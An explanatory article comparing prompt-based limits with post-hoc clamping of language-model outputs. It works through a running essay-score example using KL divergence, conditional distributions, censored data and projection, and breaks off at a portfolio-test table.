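# Prompt constraints and post-hoc clamping: what each does to a language model's output distribution

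## What are the two ways of keeping a model's output within bounds?

Prompt constraints and clamping are two ways to keep a large language model's output within limits. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in a text called the prompt and produces more text. Someone who uses one to grade essays may need every grade to be 10 or lower. A prompt constraint puts that limit in the prompt, as an instruction or through examples. Clamping leaves the prompt unchanged and uses ordinary code to replace any grade above 10 with 10.

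The choice between the two methods hardly matters for a single grade. It starts to matter when someone averages a thousand grades, compares their spread between two schools, or treats simulated answers as if they were a sample of people. These uses depend on the model's output distribution, which is the probability it gives to each possible complete output for a given prompt, and the two methods affect that distribution in quite different ways.

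### From a prompt to a distribution

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one candidate at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then appends the candidate and runs the model again on the longer text. If it drew "all", the model now gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The process repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a maximum length.

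The units in this loop are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. Text in other languages tends to be split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

Because each step gives a probability, multiplying the steps gives the probability of a whole output. For a prompt $x$ and an output made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

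$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

So "all the" follows "So long and thanks for" with probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats estimating the probability of a token sequence as the core objective of language modeling. The full list of possible outputs and their probabilities is too long to write out for essays, but it can fit on one line when a model replies with a single number.

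One setting changes the list without any change to the prompt. The model first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. As *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) sets out, the temperature $T$ divides the scores before that step:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

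At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay as they are. At $T = 0.5$ the formula squares each probability and rescales, so the four words above go from 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 to about 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02. As $T$ approaches 0, this becomes greedy decoding, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes as always picking the highest-probability token. Anthropic warns that identical inputs can still produce different outputs at temperature 0. So "the model's distribution" is shorthand for its distribution at a particular temperature, and any fair comparison of two methods has to hold the temperature fixed.

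A base model has only had pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It can answer a question because answers tend to follow questions in that text, but Anthropic notes that pretrained models are not inherently good at following instructions. Instruction tuning trains the model further on questions and answers or other instructions, which Jurafsky and Martin number in the hundreds of thousands. Developers often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank sample outputs and the model learns to produce outputs like the higher-ranked ones. Most people who type "give a score of at most 10" are using a tuned model. A base model might just as easily continue that sentence with another instruction.

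Tuning makes instructions work much better, but they work the same way in tuned and untuned models. Jurafsky and Martin call this conditional generation, in which the model produces tokens according to their probability given the text so far. A limit in the prompt is part of that text, and the sampling loop does not check the output against it.

### Measuring how far two distributions differ

To say that a method distorts a distribution, one needs some measure of distance. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $Q$ and $P$ over the same outputs,

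$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_y Q(y) \log \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

The divergence measures how badly $P$ predicts outputs drawn from $Q$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Terms with $Q(y) = 0$ count as zero, and the divergence is infinite if any output has positive probability under $Q$ but zero probability under $P$.

In the temperature example, let $P$ be the four-word distribution at temperature 1 and $Q$ the one at 0.5. With natural logarithms, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is about 0.083, while $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is about 0.109. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. From here on, $P$ is the model's original distribution and $Q$ is the distribution that results from applying a constraint.

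### A score that should be at most 10

Suppose a developer asks a model to score an essay and wants a number no higher than 10, but the prompt doesn't mention the limit. With that prompt the model gives these answers (the figures are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy):

| Score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

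The constraint is a yes-or-no test of whether the number is at most 10. The scores 12 and 20 fail it, so one answer in five is out of bounds.

These probabilities are for complete answers, but the model generates one token at a time. If it writes numbers one digit at a time, the answer 12 takes two steps. The first digit is 1 with probability 0.20, and the second is then 2 with probability 0.75 or 0 with probability 0.25, which gives 0.15 for 12 and 0.05 for 10. A first digit of 1 therefore does not determine whether the answer will pass. Neither does a first digit of 2, after which the answer ends with probability 2/3 and otherwise becomes 20.

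The first remedy is to change the prompt. The developer can add the sentence "The score must be at most 10" or include a few essays graded 4, 7 and 9. With only the examples, the model has to infer the limit from the grades. Either way, the model now computes its probabilities from a different text, so the table above no longer applies. The developer can't derive the new table from the old one. They have to run the model on the new prompt many times and count the scores, or read the token probabilities if the provider exposes them.

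The second way is to clamp the model's output afterward with the rule min(max(*x*, lower), upper). With bounds of 0 and 10, the max step raises anything below 0 to 0, and the min step then lowers anything above 10 to 10. A 6 stays 6, a 12 or a 20 becomes 10, and a −3 would become 0. The new distribution can be computed from the old table by adding the entries for values that become the same number, without running the model again. Clamping also keeps every output within the bounds, which a prompt can't guarantee.

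Clamping requires outputs that have an order, such as scores, because it needs a nearest allowed value. A paragraph that contains a forbidden word has no obvious nearest allowed paragraph, so software that repairs text needs a separate rule.

### Clamping, rejecting, asking again and withholding

Clamping is one of several things code can do with an output that fails a test. Guardrails AI makes software that runs such tests, called validators, and lets the developer choose what happens when an output fails. The table takes its actions from Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* and applies each one to a score of 12.

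| Action | What the software does | Result for a score of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| fix | Replaces the value with a correction that the validator supplies | 10, if the correction is the nearest bound |
| reask | Prompts the model again and tells it which test failed | A new answer to a new prompt |
| filter | Drops the failing field and keeps the rest of a structured output | No score, though a written comment beside it would survive |
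| refrain | Returns nothing | No output at all |
| noop | Logs the failure | 12 |
| exception | Raises an error | Whatever the developer's error handling does |
| fix_reask | Applies the fix, tests again, and asks again only if that fails | 10, on the same condition as for fix |

A developer can also supply a custom function. Only "fix" and the first half of "fix_reask" among the built-in actions edit the answer, and they clamp it only when the correction is the nearest bound. In the documentation's example, a validator detects swear words and its fix deletes them, so "damn you!" becomes "you!". Another example takes fast food orders and sets "fix" on a quantity that must be between 1 and 10. If that fix returned the nearest bound, a customer who wanted twelve burgers would get ten, and the order would not show the original request.

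"Filter" and "refrain" are both forms of rejecting, which leaves a gap where the bad value was and doesn't change the values that passed. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) used this approach on four models' answers to questions from Eurobarometer, a European opinion survey. It kept only responses that could be read as a number from 1 to 4 and counted the rest as missing. Clamping would have turned a stray 5 into a 4 and raised the average. The choice made no difference here because every response in the final datasets was in range.

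"Reask" is a prompt constraint, though it is harder to classify because a failed output triggers it. It writes a new prompt that includes the error message, whereas rejection sampling discards a bad answer and samples again from the same prompt until one passes.

It is hard to say how often developers pick each action, but the defaults and the advice tend not to favor silent repair. The ready-made range test in Guardrails AI's *Valid Range* defaults to "noop", so a developer who sets only a range gets a log entry and the original number. Its usage example uses "exception", so a pet's age of 15 produces an error message when the limit is 10. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends exceptions once an application becomes complex and describes fixes and reasks as useful for simple cases.

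### Two meanings of "guardrail"

The word "guardrail" is often used in discussions of these methods, and it covers controls on both a model's input and its output. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, which documents the company's guardrails library, lists input rails that check and clean what the user sends, output rails that filter, edit or block what the model returns, and several kinds that act in between. One of these, the dialog rail, affects how the software prompts the model, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*. Amazon's cloud service also lets customers set one action for prompts and another for responses, such as blocking the content or masking the sensitive parts, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

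Some researchers use "guardrail" more narrowly. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) defines a guardrail as a filter or modification layer that acts after generation, and writes the final output as $y' = G(M(y \mid x))$, where $M$ is the model and $G$ the guardrail. Clamping fits that definition, but the three types of guardrail the paper tests all return the output unchanged or return nothing, so its results are about rejecting outputs.

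A prompt can also be part of an output-side guardrail. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) turns a general-purpose model into a filter mainly by writing its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives it. Only the judging model receives that prompt, and the output distribution of the model being judged stays the same until the judge blocks something. When "prompt guardrail" means a prompt constraint, the limit is in the input of the model that generates the answer.

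### The claim

People who choose between prompting and clamping often assume that clamping distorts the model's output distribution and that prompting does not. Either claim could be true without the other.

The first half has an obvious basis, since a score of 10 after clamping may be a genuine 10 or may have started as a 12 or a 20, and you can't tell which from the number alone. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) makes a related complaint, that current methods of rejecting a model's undesired outputs either require too much computation or badly distort the distribution. But the paper is about rejection, not clamping, and doesn't compare rejection with a limit in the prompt, so it is at most indirect support.

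The second half relies on the fact that a prompted model produces each answer itself, with nobody editing the result. This doesn't guarantee that the answers keep their old proportions, because the added sentence changes the text from which the model computes every probability. A model told to stay at or below 10 might keep 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in their old ratio of 2:4:6:3:1, or it might start giving 8 far more often.

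Both halves of the claim also depend on what "distort" means. If it means any change at all, every remedy that works distorts the distribution, because it has to remove the combined probability of 0.20 on the scores 12 and 20. The claim is only interesting if there is a standard for where that 0.20 should go. The obvious candidate is the conditional distribution, which divides it among the allowed scores in proportion to their original probabilities.

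## What would an undistorted constrained output be?

"Undistorted" could mean at least four things. It could mean that nobody edited the answer after the model produced it, or that the distribution is the same as it was without the constraint. It could also mean that the forbidden answers are gone and the allowed ones have kept their relative proportions, which gives the conditional distribution. Finally, it could mean that the answers match something outside the model, such as the scores that real teachers would give. A method can meet one of these standards and badly fail another, so whether prompting distorts the distribution depends on which standard is used.

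### Unedited outputs and unchanged distributions

Output sampled from a prompted model is unedited, even when the prompt is terrible. If the developer writes "Give every essay a 10", the model will probably comply, and its scores will then carry no information about the essays.

An unedited answer has some value, because editing one part can make it inconsistent with the rest. If a model writes a score and a comment in the same draw and code then changes the score from 12 to 10, the comment may still explain a 12. But this consistency within a single answer doesn't affect how often the model gives each score.

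Keeping the distribution unchanged is a much stronger standard. No effective method can meet it in the essay example, because it must move the 0.20 probability on the scores 12 and 20 to allowed scores. One way to measure the change is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. If the original model obeys a constraint with probability $Z$, any distribution that always obeys it is at least $1 - Z$ away, because the forbidden outputs lose that much probability and the allowed ones gain it. Here the minimum is 0.20. It would be zero only if the original model never broke the constraint, which would make imposing it unnecessary.

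### Keeping the odds of the allowed answers

Since some change is unavoidable, the next best thing is to remove the forbidden answers and otherwise leave the model's preferences alone. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, make this precise. They write $a(y)$ for the probability that the original model gives to a complete output $y$ (the distribution called $P$ above) and $b(y)$ for the constraint, which is 1 if $y$ passes and 0 if it fails. Their ideal is

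$$g(y) = \frac{a(y)\,b(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y a(y)\,b(y).$$

Multiplying by $b$ sets the forbidden outputs to zero, and dividing by $Z$ makes the rest sum to one again. $Z$ is the acceptance rate, the probability that the original model obeys the constraint without hearing about it. If $Z$ is zero, the original model has no allowed answers to rescale and $g$ doesn't exist. For the essay scores, $Z$ is 0.80:

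| Score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $a$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Conditional, $g$ | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |

Every allowed score ends up with 1.25 times its old probability, so a 4 is still twice as likely as a 2, and a 6 is still six times as likely as a 10. *AdapTrack* (2025), which proposes a method of constrained generation, states the goal in these terms. For any two valid outputs $y$ and $y'$,

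$$\frac{g(y)}{g(y')} = \frac{a(y)}{a(y')}.$$

Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, point out that conditioning is the only method that preserves the relative probabilities of everything the constraint allows. Preserving them requires multiplying all the allowed probabilities by the same number, and only $1/Z$ makes the results sum to one.

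The distribution $g$ preserves the odds but changes other features of the original. The average score falls from 7.3 to 5.625, because the removed scores were the highest. This makes $g$ the wrong target when the average needs to stay the same.

The probabilities of individual tokens can change even more. Lipkin and colleagues give an example in which a model writes two letters, each *a* or *b*, and the constraint allows only *aa* and *ba*. The model starts with *a* with probability 0.9, and then writes *b* with probability 0.99, which breaks the constraint. When it starts with *b*, it writes *a* next with probability 0.99. The original probabilities are therefore 0.009 for *aa* and 0.099 for *ba*. Conditioning raises them to 0.083 and 0.917, which keeps their 1:11 ratio but lowers the probability that the first letter is *a* from 0.9 to 0.083.

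The same happens to the essay scores if the model writes them digit by digit. The probability that the first digit is 1 falls from 0.20 to 0.0625, because most answers that began with 1 were 12s. A model that generates one token at a time would have to account for this when it generates the first token, and Kim and colleagues prove that for some models and constraints no practical next-token model can reproduce $g$.

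### Why it is the smallest change

$g$ is also the smallest change that removes every forbidden output, if KL divergence is the measure. Let $p$ be any distribution that obeys the constraint. Wherever $p(y)$ is positive, $b(y)$ is 1, so $a(y) = Z\,g(y)$. Substituting this into the definition gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, a) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{Z\,g(y)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, g) - \log Z.$$

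(If $p$ includes an output that the original model never produces, both sides are infinite.) The last term is the same for every $p$. The term before it is never negative and is zero only when $p = g$, so $g$ has the lowest total, $-\log Z$. In the example, the minimum is $-\ln 0.80$, or 0.223 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Other distributions that satisfy the limit are farther from the original than $g$ is. The distribution that gives each of the five allowed scores a probability of 0.2 is 0.392 nats from the original, the sum of the unavoidable 0.223 and 0.169 for departing from $g$. A model that answered 6 every time would also satisfy the limit, but its distribution would be 1.204 nats from the original.

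The minimum depends on the constraint as well as the model. It is about 0.01 nats if the original model's outputs already satisfy the constraint 99% of the time, but 4.6 nats if they satisfy it 1% of the time. In the second case, even the smallest possible correction changes the distribution drastically.

This argument depends on the choice of measure. Total variation distance doesn't distinguish $g$ from many cruder solutions. For example, moving the whole 0.20 onto the score of 2 gives a distribution 0.20 away from the original, the same distance as $g$. KL divergence does distinguish them, at 0.330 nats for the cruder solution and 0.223 for $g$, but only in the order used here, since $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(a \,\|\, p)$ is infinite for every distribution $p$ that always satisfies the constraint. The argument from odds doesn't depend on any measure of distance, so it is probably the better reason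 to care about $g$.

### A rule in the prompt is also evidence

The distribution $g$ conditions on the answer being 10 or lower. Adding "The score must be at most 10" to the prompt instead conditions the model on that sentence, so it need not produce $g$.

*Generating event descriptions under syntactic and semantic constraints* (Cao, Holt and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways for a linguist to get sentences that use "hit" to mean "strike". One is to sample freely from a model and keep the sentences that qualify. The other is to write a line announcing an example of "hit" in that sense and let the model continue, treating that line as text the model could have generated itself. Given such a line, Llama 2 13B, a base model, wrote sentences such as "John hit me on the head" and "He hit the ball out of the park".

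These sentences are short and make sense on their own, like the examples in a dictionary. Cao and colleagues note that sentences from a corpus such as Reddit are often grammatically complex and need context. Sampling freely and keeping the sentences that qualify would presumably produce more sentences like those. The announcement specified only a meaning of "hit", but it also made a certain kind of document more likely.

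The same gap exists in ordinary probability. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, illustrate it with a puzzle about three prisoners, A, B and C, two of whom will be executed. A asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names C. If A conditions on the event that C will die, A's chance of survival rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Now suppose A knows that the jailer avoids naming C whenever he can. The jailer would have named B if B were going to die, so B must be the survivor and A's chance is zero. C dies in both versions, but what A can conclude from the jailer's answer depends on the circumstances in which the jailer would name C.

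Grünwald and Halpern also show that, if the speaker only says true things, the two kinds of conditioning agree exactly when the statement is equally probable in every situation where it is true.

To apply this to the scores, imagine that the original table describes a large collection of graded essays, and that the sentence about the limit accompanies some of them. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{score} \mid \text{sentence}) \propto P(\text{score}) \times P(\text{sentence} \mid \text{score}).$$

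The result equals $g$ only if the sentence is equally common alongside 2s, 4s, 6s, 8s and 10s and never appears alongside a 12 or a 20. Suppose it never appears with a forbidden score but is three times as common with 8s as with the other allowed scores, perhaps because teachers who state a limit also tend to give 8s. (The factor of three is invented.) Then 8 has a probability of 0.409 instead of the 0.1875 it has under $g$, and every other allowed score is less probable than under $g$. Every score obeys the limit, but the distribution is still 0.131 nats from $g$.

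Training a language model to predict text pushes it toward similar inferences, although it doesn't look anything up in such a collection. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this in miniature with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets, contradictions included. Each article listed ten propositions by a single author, without indicating the author's type. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state after five propositions. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it wrote propositions from that type's set 89% of the time.

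Real models and authors are much messier than this example, as Andreas acknowledges, but it shows why a model can infer more from text than its literal content. "The score must be at most 10" could suggest a school that grades out of ten, or an automated test with terse replies. Either context would change the relative odds of the allowed scores as well as lower the chance of a 12.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) calls this kind of conditioning an "observation conditional". A user may want the model to continue an article that really appeared on the New York Times website, but can only supply text, such as the words "New York Times". Anyone can write those words, so the prompt makes the real newspaper a more likely source only to the extent that such words usually come from it.

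The account is less certain for tuned models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that post-training refines one character, the Assistant, and that the model goes on predicting what this character would write. On that view, a rule in the prompt is evidence about whom the Assistant is working for and what they want. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this picture is, and Hubinger and colleagues were similarly unsure whether prediction is the best way to understand models trained on human feedback.

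We need an experiment to find out how far a given prompt's output distribution is from $g$. The two could be very close, but in Kim and colleagues' experiments, prompted outputs were less diverse than samples from $g$.

### Is the conditional distribution the right goal?

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence in favor of $g$. It treats the original model as a prior belief about good outputs and the constraint as new information, which makes $g$ the updated belief. The paper compares several sampling methods on four tasks, including writing data-science code and designing molecules, and estimates the KL divergence between each method's outputs and $g$. On a given problem, the best-performing methods tended to be closer to $g$. This is a good reason to preserve a model's odds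 when the model is competent at the task. It is weaker evidence for using $g$ to produce a thousand essay scores, because the spread of the scores also has to be right.

The main objection to $g$ is that it inherits any mistake in the original distribution. Suppose the model in the running example gave some 12s and 20s because it was grading out of 20, so that 8 was a poor score. $g$ discards the answers that rated the essay highly and keeps the 8s as if they meant 8 out of 10. Its average is 5.625, whereas halving every original score would give an average of 3.65. A sentence in the prompt about the limit might get the model to switch to a ten-point scale, which is what the developer wanted, even though the resulting distribution could be far from $g$. In this case the main benefit of prompting is the extra information it gives the model.

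The constraint can be mistaken too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if the test $b$ doesn't capture the real requirement, their method can still return undesirable outputs that pass it. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) distinguishes between the programs a model is likely to write, the programs people want, and the programs a constraint allows. It finds that constraining a model's output sometimes makes its code less likely to work. One possible explanation is that the constraints were a poor fit for the programs people wanted. Another is that the constraints, which act on unfinished programs during generation, pulled the output away from $g$, which would be a reason to stay closer to $g$.

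Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, suggest asking both what distribution the model produces and what distribution it should match. One of their examples is GPT-4o, which may answer 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number between 1 and 10. A fair draw would produce 7 only 10% of the time. All the answers are in range, so $g$ is identical to the original distribution and just as biased. If the user then allowed only odd numbers, $g$ would divide 7's share by a $Z$ of at most one, so the share could not fall and would probably rise.

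In that example the request implies the target, but in other cases the target is a set of real answers that researchers have to collect. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, asked three models to predict how 340 participants in a US survey had answered a question about whether vaccines are safe. They queried each model ten times per person and took its most common answer. About 26% of the real participants had chosen the neutral option, but the models chose it for 0%, 1% and 5% of them. GPT-5.4-mini put everyone in the two "agree" categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree, when only 4% had. Requiring answers to fall on the five-point scale would not fix these errors, because the wrong answers are all on the scale.

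A model can also come close to the human average and still get the distribution wrong. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with those Korean shoppers gave in a 2010 experiment on buying instant noodles under 12 promotions. Some models came reasonably close to the human averages for the number of packs bought. Moon and colleagues also measured how many packs they would have to shift each model's distribution by to turn it into the human one. The best model was 1.467 packs away on average, while a baseline that ignored the promotions and always returned the pooled human distribution was 0.641 away. The models were much better at predicting which brand people would choose, and several beat every baseline, so a model that does poorly on one question may still do well on another.

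There also isn't always a single original distribution to preserve. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behavior, finds that base models tend to be more accurate on questions where people disagree, and instruction-tuned models on questions where people mostly agree. Even a single model's distribution can depend on how the question is asked. On one US survey, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) finds that models asked to state a group's distribution of answers came much closer to the real one (scoring 0.011 to 0.023, where 0 is a perfect match) than models asked for single answers (0.056 to 0.090). So a model may describe a population well but sample from it badly, and $g$ preserves only the sampling odds.

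A developer who has teachers' scores for the same essays should compare the model's scores with those, and give little weight to $g$ if it disagrees with the teachers. Many developers have no such data, and for them $g$ is a reasonable default because defining it requires only the model and the rule.

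## What does clamping do to the distribution?

Clamping leaves the probability of every value strictly inside the bounds as it was and moves all the out-of-range probability onto the nearest bound. With an upper bound $u$ and an original distribution $a$, the clamped distribution $c$ is

$$c(y) = a(y)\ \text{ for } y < u, \qquad c(u) = a(u) + \sum_{y > u} a(y).$$

In the essay example, the 12s and 20s join the genuine 10s, so the probability of a 10 rises from 0.05 to 0.25.

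| Score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $a$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Clamped, $c$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional, $g$ | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |

The odds among 2, 4, 6 and 8 are the same in all three rows. Clamping distorts the distribution only at 10, where it creates a point mass (a concentration of probability on a single value). Before clamping, a 6 was six times as likely as a 10, but afterwards it is only 1.2 times as likely. Four out of five 10s in the clamped output were originally a 12 or a 20.

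The divergence from the conditional distribution depends only on the acceptance rate $Z$ and on what happens at the bound:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c \,\|\, g) = \log Z + c(u) \log \frac{c(u)}{a(u)}.$$

Here that is −0.223 + 0.402, or 0.179 nats. A uniform distribution over the five allowed scores, which ignores the model's probabilities, is 0.169 nats from $g$, so clamping does slightly worse by this measure.

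The divergence is also sensitive to how often the model would have given the bound without clamping. If the limit were 9, the 10s, 12s and 20s would all become 9s, and the divergence would be infinite because the model never answers 9 by itself. Yet clamping would do the least harm to someone reading the results in this case, because every 9 would be recognizable as a clamped value.

### Censored and truncated data

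Statisticians have long distinguished truncated data from censored data. In truncated data, values beyond a threshold are missing, and nobody knows how many there were. In censored data, those values are recorded only as being at or beyond the threshold. For example, if an insurance policy pays at most $100,000, the insurer may record a $250,000 loss as $100,000. Clamped scores resemble these censored records, while the conditional distribution describes truncated data.

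Truncation loses more information than clamping. If a second school had 60% of the model's scores above 10 and each allowed score were half as likely as in the table, the two schools would have the same conditional distribution. After clamping, though, 25% of scores would be at 10 in the first school and 62.5% in the second. Neither method preserves how far above the limit the scores were. If the 12s and 20s in the table swapped probabilities, the original mean would rise from 7.3 to 8.1, but the clamped and conditional distributions wouldn't change.

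Properly censored data mark which values hit the limit, but a clamped 10 in a spreadsheet usually has no such mark. A developer who saves a flag with each clamped value can use censored regression models, which treat a flagged 10 as "more than 10".

Papers relevant to clamping use the word "truncation" for different operations. Much of this work comes from data privacy, where agencies add random noise to statistics before publishing them and sometimes get impossible values. *The Bounded Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (2018) uses "truncation" for clamping, such as changing a count of −1.71 to 0. Liu (2016), in *Statistical Properties of Sanitized Results from Differentially Private Laplace Mechanism*, uses it for redrawing until a value is in range, and calls clamping "boundary inflated truncation".

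### Mean, spread and tails

If the aim is to keep summary statistics close to the original ones, clamping does better than conditioning in the essay example.

| | Original | Clamped | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.3 | 6.5 | 5.625 |
| Standard deviation | 4.16 | 2.60 | 2.15 |
| 70th percentile | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Share of scores at 10 or above | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |

When any distribution is clamped only at an upper bound, the clamped mean can't be below the conditional mean or above the original mean. The clamped mean is a weighted average of the conditional mean and the bound, here 0.80 × 5.625 + 0.20 × 10 = 6.5. The conditional mean can't exceed the bound, so the average can't be below the conditional mean. Clamping to an upper bound never raises a score, so the clamped mean can't exceed the original mean.

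With two bounds there is no such general rule, because errors at the two ends can cancel. Liu proves a version for Laplace noise, a symmetric, sharply peaked distribution often used in privacy research: the clamped average is never further from the true value than the average from redrawing. Simulations with 500 noisy copies of a set of variances and covariances were consistent with the proof, and the bias from both methods shrank as the underlying dataset grew.

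In *Posterior Projection for Inference in Constrained Spaces*, Astfalck, Sen and colleagues (2018) work out a similar case, a normal distribution that must not go below zero. If its mean and variance are both 1, about 16% of draws are negative. Clamping sets these draws to zero, which gives a mean of 1.08 and a variance of 0.75. Conditioning on the draw not being negative gives a mean of 1.29 and a variance of 0.63.

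Clamping looks much worse than redrawing when the original spread is far wider than the allowed range. Liu shows that, as the noise grows without limit, clamped values end up entirely on the two bounds, whereas redrawn values spread evenly between them. On a scale from 0 to 10, the variance is then 25 for clamping and 8.3 for redrawing. Someone who saw only the clamped scores might think the graders were sharply divided, when in fact the model was unable to use the scale.

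By one measure, clamping is the smallest possible change. Astfalck and colleagues prove that moving each value to the nearest allowed one minimizes the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In the essay example, the clamped distribution is 2.37 points from the original and $g$ is 2.91 points from it. By KL divergence, $g$ is closer, because KL divergence ignores how far apart two scores are and so counts recording a 20 as a 10 as no worse than recording a 12 as a 10.

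For a quantity of fertilizer or a thermostat setting, the size of the change probably matters most. The point mass matters more to someone reporting how many essays earned exactly 10, since clamping makes that number five times too high. In some applications, a point mass is desirable. *Bayesian Inference with Projected Densities* (2022) uses projection to reconstruct images, where a pixel may really be exactly zero, because a projected distribution can give exact zeros positive probability and a smooth one can't.

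Clamping can also bring individual answers closer to the truth while making their average less accurate. Suppose a town has one resident in some category, and noise turns that count into −2 or 4 with equal probability. The average is 1, which is correct. Clamping at zero changes the possible counts to 0 and 4, which raises the average to 2. But it also reduces the error of the lower count from three to one, so the average squared error falls from 9 to 5. Likewise, if an essay deserves at most 10, clamping a score of 12 to 10 always brings it closer to the right grade.

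### When several bounds interact

Finding the nearest allowed value for one number is trivial. When several numbers are linked, finding the nearest allowed combination is a small optimization problem called projection, and projecting can change numbers that broke no rule.

Suppose a model splits some savings into 70% for fund A, 20% for B and 10% for C, and no fund may exceed 50%. Clamping A alone leaves 20% of the money unassigned. Projection instead picks the nearest allowed portfolio that adds up to 100%, which by straight-line distance is 50%, 30% and 20%. This doubles C, which was already within the limit, and changes the ratio of B to C from 2:1 to 3:2. Dividing the spare 20% between B and C in proportion would have kept their ratio but would not have given the nearest portfolio. So when numbers are linked, as by a fixed total, projection can change the odds inside the bounds as well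 as those at the edge.

The US census has the same problem on a much larger scale. County populations must add up to the state's, and none can be negative, but the noise added to protect privacy breaks both rules. *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (Zhu, Van Hentenryck and Fioretto, 2020) shows that enforcing only the totals introduces no bias if the noise is symmetric, because each error is as likely as its opposite and the two still cancel after the adjustment. Forbidding negative counts breaks this symmetry, because it raises a −5 to 0 but leaves a +5 unchanged.

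*Integer Subspace Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that, when the state total is fixed, small counties tend to come out too large and large counties too small, because the people added to some counties must be taken from others. The paper also argues that the bias varies in size, and that banning negative counts has almost no effect where counts are large compared with the noise. The equivalent for a language model is an acceptance rate near one.

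Text is even harder to clamp. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) gives the example of a passage with limits on both difficulty and length. Simplifying the passage changes its length, and shortening it can remove facts. In the paper's design, the model rewrites the passage and code only decides whether to accept the result.

### A test on investment portfolios

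*BiasMix-Finance* (Kukreja, Kukreja et al., 2026) tested projection on portfolios that Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano and Llama 3.3 70B drafted from 16 exchange-traded funds. Each scenario combined an investor profile (conservative, moderate or aggressive) with a nudge toward a bad habit, such as "Strongly prefer VGT" (a technology fund). The caps covered volatility, fees, concentration, the largest single holding and the largest sector. A conservative investor could have at most 25% in one fund and 30% in one sector, and an aggressive investor 45% and 50%.

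Each model used three methods: answering directly, criticizing and correcting its own draft, and producing five candidates from which the software chose the one that broke the caps least. Each of the nine combinations of model and method covered the same 21 held-out scenarios, giving 189 drafts. When a draft broke a cap, a solver searched for the nearest portfolio that satisfied all the caps. The solver also slightly favored lower volatility and stayed just inside some limits, so the correction is only approximately a projection. The table gives the share of first drafts that broke at least one cap, with the median correction distance in parentheses.

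| Model | Direct | Self-critique | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
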